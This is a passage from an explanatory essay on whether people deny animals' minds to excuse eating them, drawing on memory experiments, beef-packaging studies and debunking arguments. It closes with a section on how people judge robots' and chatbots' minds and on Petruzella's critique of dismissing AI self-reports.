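| Dogs; pigs | 254 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| Pigs in a sanctuary; pigs bound for slaughter | 248 | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| An invented animal kept as a pet; the same animal hunted for food | 379 | 0.42 | −0.14 |
| The same invented animal | 1,000 | 0.18 | −0.01 |

All the biases in favour of pets and sanctuary pigs were statistically significant, but none of the figures for food animals was. By this standard, meat eaters judged the minds of the animals they eat fairly and overestimated the minds of the animals they keep. So when people see more mind in dogs than in pigs, some of the gap may come from overestimating dogs. Vegetarians and vegans overestimated the minds of both kinds of animal.

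A food label may still have a small effect. In the third experiment, another group read that the invented animal lived in the wild, and their bias was 0.10. The difference between this group and those who read that the animal was hunted was not quite significant (p = 0.056). When participants retook the memory test a week later, they were more inclined to think they had read the unfavourable statements. But this happened whatever the animal's relationship with people, so a wish to excuse eating it can't be the whole explanation.

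In the largest experiment, half the participants learned whether the animal was a pet or food only after they had read the article, and they showed the same bias as the others. This counts against one version of the objectification account, in which a food label distracts people from an animal's abilities as they read about them.

However, the researchers chose to include eight statements of each kind, so a reader who remembers both kinds equally well can still be wrong about pigs. If pigs really have 14 of the 16 abilities, that reader will underestimate pigs.

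### Why experts can't settle it

Experts disagree about animal minds, which makes it hard to check the public's beliefs against theirs. In the University of Kent's *Why people struggle to believe that animals are capable of feelings*, Leach says there is no longer any meaningful scientific disagreement about the sentience of many animals, including pigs. Yet his paper on Bayes' theorem calls the scientific literature on animal minds incomplete and controversial. Both statements can be true if scientists agree that pigs can suffer but disagree about whether pigs can plan or use tools.

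Birch (2024), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial*, writes that scientists argue much less than they once did over whether vertebrates and many invertebrates are conscious. But in a survey of animal-behaviour researchers, 72 per cent attributed emotions to cephalopods such as octopuses and a sizeable minority did not, according to Emory University's *A Snapshot of Scientific Thought on Emotions in Animals* (2024). Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), who ran the survey, also report that researchers assumed emotions and consciousness were absent when they were unsure. This may be sensible caution, but someone who always resolves doubt this way will more often make the mistake of denying emotions or consciousness that an animal has.

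Jaeger, Leach and Zipple (2025), in *Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals*, set out to compare 444 Americans with 100 animal researchers because they lacked an unambiguous benchmark. Such a comparison can show whether the public is more sceptical than the experts, but not which group is right. Scientists who experiment on animals may also play down animals' minds to excuse their own use of them.

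### What people do with the facts

If people deny animals' minds for convenience, telling them the facts may not help much. In 2016 Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan tested whether an animal's intelligence affects the moral standing people give it. According to *Animals Like Us* (Choueiki, Geuens and Vermeir, 2021), they found that intelligence mattered for tapirs and an invented species but not for pigs, the only one of the three that the participants ate.

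Familiarity could explain this without motivated reasoning. Most people know little about tapirs, so being told that they are clever could change their whole impression, whereas they already have a settled view of pigs. But familiarity can't explain Riley's replication of a related result, because both judgments in it were about pigs. Participants took pigs' intelligence into account when they imagined other people's moral judgments but not when they made their own.

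People can also avoid learning the facts (strategic ignorance). Leach and colleagues cite a study in which a desire to eat meat predicted which evidence about animals' minds people preferred to see, a pattern they call "arguably mind-denying". Their own accuracy studies could not detect this because the researchers chose what evidence participants saw. Someone who reasons perfectly from what she has read about pigs may still hold an unjustified belief if she deliberately avoided other evidence.

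Choueiki and colleagues tried putting facts about cows' minds on beef packaging, where meat eaters would have trouble avoiding them. In two online experiments with 275 people each, participants saw a pack of four beef burgers. The pack had no sticker, a sticker with only a photograph of a cow, or a sticker that presented cows as intelligent, sociable or able to feel pain. They then said how likely they were to buy the burgers and whether the packaging could help them eat less beef.

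In the first experiment, people who saw one of the three messages were less likely to say they would buy the burgers than people who saw no message. But only the message about pain lowered this intention more than the plain photograph did. The researchers had worded the other two positively, so for the second experiment they rewrote them to describe cows losing loved ones and being denied mental stimulation. The rewritten messages worked about as well as the one about pain. None of the three lowered intention to buy more than the photograph did, but those about pain and lost loved ones did more to make people want to eat less beef.

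Suffering seems to have mattered more than cleverness. In the first experiment, only the pain message clearly increased the guilt people expected to feel if they ate the burgers, while in the second all three messages did. This supports the first step of the dissonance account, that people care about harming beings that can suffer. It doesn't show that the stickers reversed mind denial, because Choueiki and colleagues didn't ask the people who saw the burgers how much mind they thought cows had. They also measured intentions, and people who say they wouldn't buy the burgers may still buy them.

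### Accepting a mind and giving it little weight

A meat eater can believe everything on such a sticker and conclude that cows are clever but that people may still eat them. New facts can directly correct a denial of mind, but not a moral judgment that the mind counts for little.

In the largest memory experiment, 1,000 meat eaters all read about the same invented animal's abilities, but some learned that it was a pet and others that people hunted it for food. Those who learned it was food saw slightly less mind in it (d = 0.15) and thought it would suffer slightly less if harmed (d = 0.20). Their moral concern, measured by questions about how wrong it would be to harm or eat it and how guilty they would feel, was much lower (d = 0.64). The tree kangaroo experiment found that a food label had a much larger effect on perceived suffering, but it had far fewer participants and didn't compare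 food with pets.

People's responses to evidence in the Bayesian studies were also nearly unrelated to their moral concern. Among meat eaters who judged pigs, the correlation between shifting towards the view that pigs have minds and thinking it wrong to harm a pig was −0.02. These people already thought it quite wrong to harm, hurt or kill a pig (an average of 5.93 out of 7), so new evidence had limited room to raise their concern. They ate meat despite this concern, and many of them may not need to be told that pigs have minds, or even that killing them is wrong.

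### Does a convenient belief count as evidence?

Some philosophers use debunking arguments, which try to undermine a belief by showing where it came from. Applied to animals' minds, the argument runs like this:

1. Meat eaters think the animals they eat have little mind because they want to excuse eating them.
2. This wish would lead them to the same belief whether or not it was true.
3. A belief that people would hold whether or not it was true is no evidence of its truth.
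4. So the fact that meat eaters think these animals have little mind is no evidence that they do.

The third premise follows from Bayes' theorem. Treat the meat eater's opinion as a hint that is equally likely to appear whether or not pigs feel empathy. A person who is 60 per cent sure that they do should then stay at 60:

(0.60 × 1/2) / (0.60 × 1/2 + 0.40 × 1/2) = 0.60

The conclusion is that the opinion should be ignored, not that it is false. The oyster lover's motive is not a reason to think that oysters suffer.

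One reply is that the belief may have independent support. The marine biologist can point to the oyster's nervous system, which would be equally good evidence if she hated oysters. A meat eater with similar evidence about pigs could keep her belief, though she should check whether she would accept equally strong evidence for the opposite conclusion.

The first premise also goes beyond what the experiments show. Reading about slaughter lowered ratings by 0.15 points in the large replication. If the wish to excuse meat caused the whole drop, the argument undermines those 0.15 points but not the rest of the judgment. A lifetime of eating meat may already have lowered the first rating, and vegetarians and vegans in the Bayesian studies did rate pigs' minds higher than meat eaters did (5.42 against 4.92 out of 7). But vegetarians aren't a neutral standard, because people who gave up pork for the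 sake of pigs have a reason to want pigs to have rich inner lives.

Motives can also lead people to see minds that aren't there. Leach and colleagues cite research in which people attributed more intention to their pets when they lacked human company. If a motive is a reason to discount a low opinion of pigs' minds, it should also be a reason to discount a high opinion of dogs' minds. That leaves the evidence from behaviour and biology, which doesn't depend on these motives.

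The debunking argument can also be made against speciesism, by claiming that people give animals less moral weight because they want to keep using them. This may be the more important target if people mostly accept that animals have minds. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, defends the common assumption that speciesism is widespread against three challenges from other philosophers. But a belief can be widespread for good reasons, so a debunking argument needs to show more than that. Moral weight can't be checked by examining a nervous system, so independent support would have to come from moral arguments.

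### Ratings of machines

People who read that a humanlike robot would die early in a radioactive mine rated it less able to understand harm than the other two groups did. If all three groups were judging the same kind of robot, at least one group's rating is wrong, because being sent to a mine doesn't change what a robot can understand. But the difference doesn't show which rating is wrong, and all three may be.

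That experiment described the robot as mentally indistinguishable from a human, so by that standard all the averages were too low. There is no such guarantee for real machines, so a person who becomes less willing to attribute feelings to a chatbot after learning that it works all night may be judging it less accurately or more accurately than before.

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that people are inconsistent about AI in another way. He borrows the philosopher Miranda Fricker's distinction between an informant, whom one can question and hold to standards of honesty, and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. His argument has five steps:

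1. People treat most AI output as testimony. They argue with it, accept corrections and rely on it.
2. In doing so, they commit themselves to assessing it as they would assess an informant's testimony.
3. They stop doing so when the output is about the system's own inner states.
4. They stop because of the topic, not because of anything that makes the particular claim unreliable.
5. So this looks more like a motivated exemption than like principled caution.

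In terms of the three questions, Petruzella alleges that the dismissal is motivated and unjustified but leaves open whether it is false. He doesn't claim that AI systems have feelings, or that people should believe output that says so. To support the claim that the dismissal is motivated, he appeals to readers' own experience and to the way companies design chatbots, and he grants that this isn't formal social science. He argues that people reason in a self-serving way, but he doesn't measure anyone's motives and so has no data showing that they do.

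The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. A reader can check a date in a history book, and can check a chatbot's expressions of uncertainty by counting how often its confident answers are right, but has no comparable way to check the chatbot's statement that it finds a problem interesting. Petruzella accepts this asymmetry but thinks it is less decisive than it appears. He also describes a "credibility trap" that gives people a reason for caution. Training can shape a system's statements about its inner states, so its claims, denials and expressions of doubt are all suspect.

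He suspects that people take reports of uncertainty seriously because they are useful, and dismiss reports of experience because they would create obligations. Researchers could test this with two statements that are equally hard to check but not equally convenient. They could show some people a chatbot's statement that it has feelings and others its statement that it has none, and ask how much each statement changes their minds. If people are only being cautious about what they can't check, they should discount both equally. People who already think that machines feel nothing would find the denial easier to believe, so the researchers would need to measure beliefs beforehand and compare the changes with what Bayes' theorem requires.
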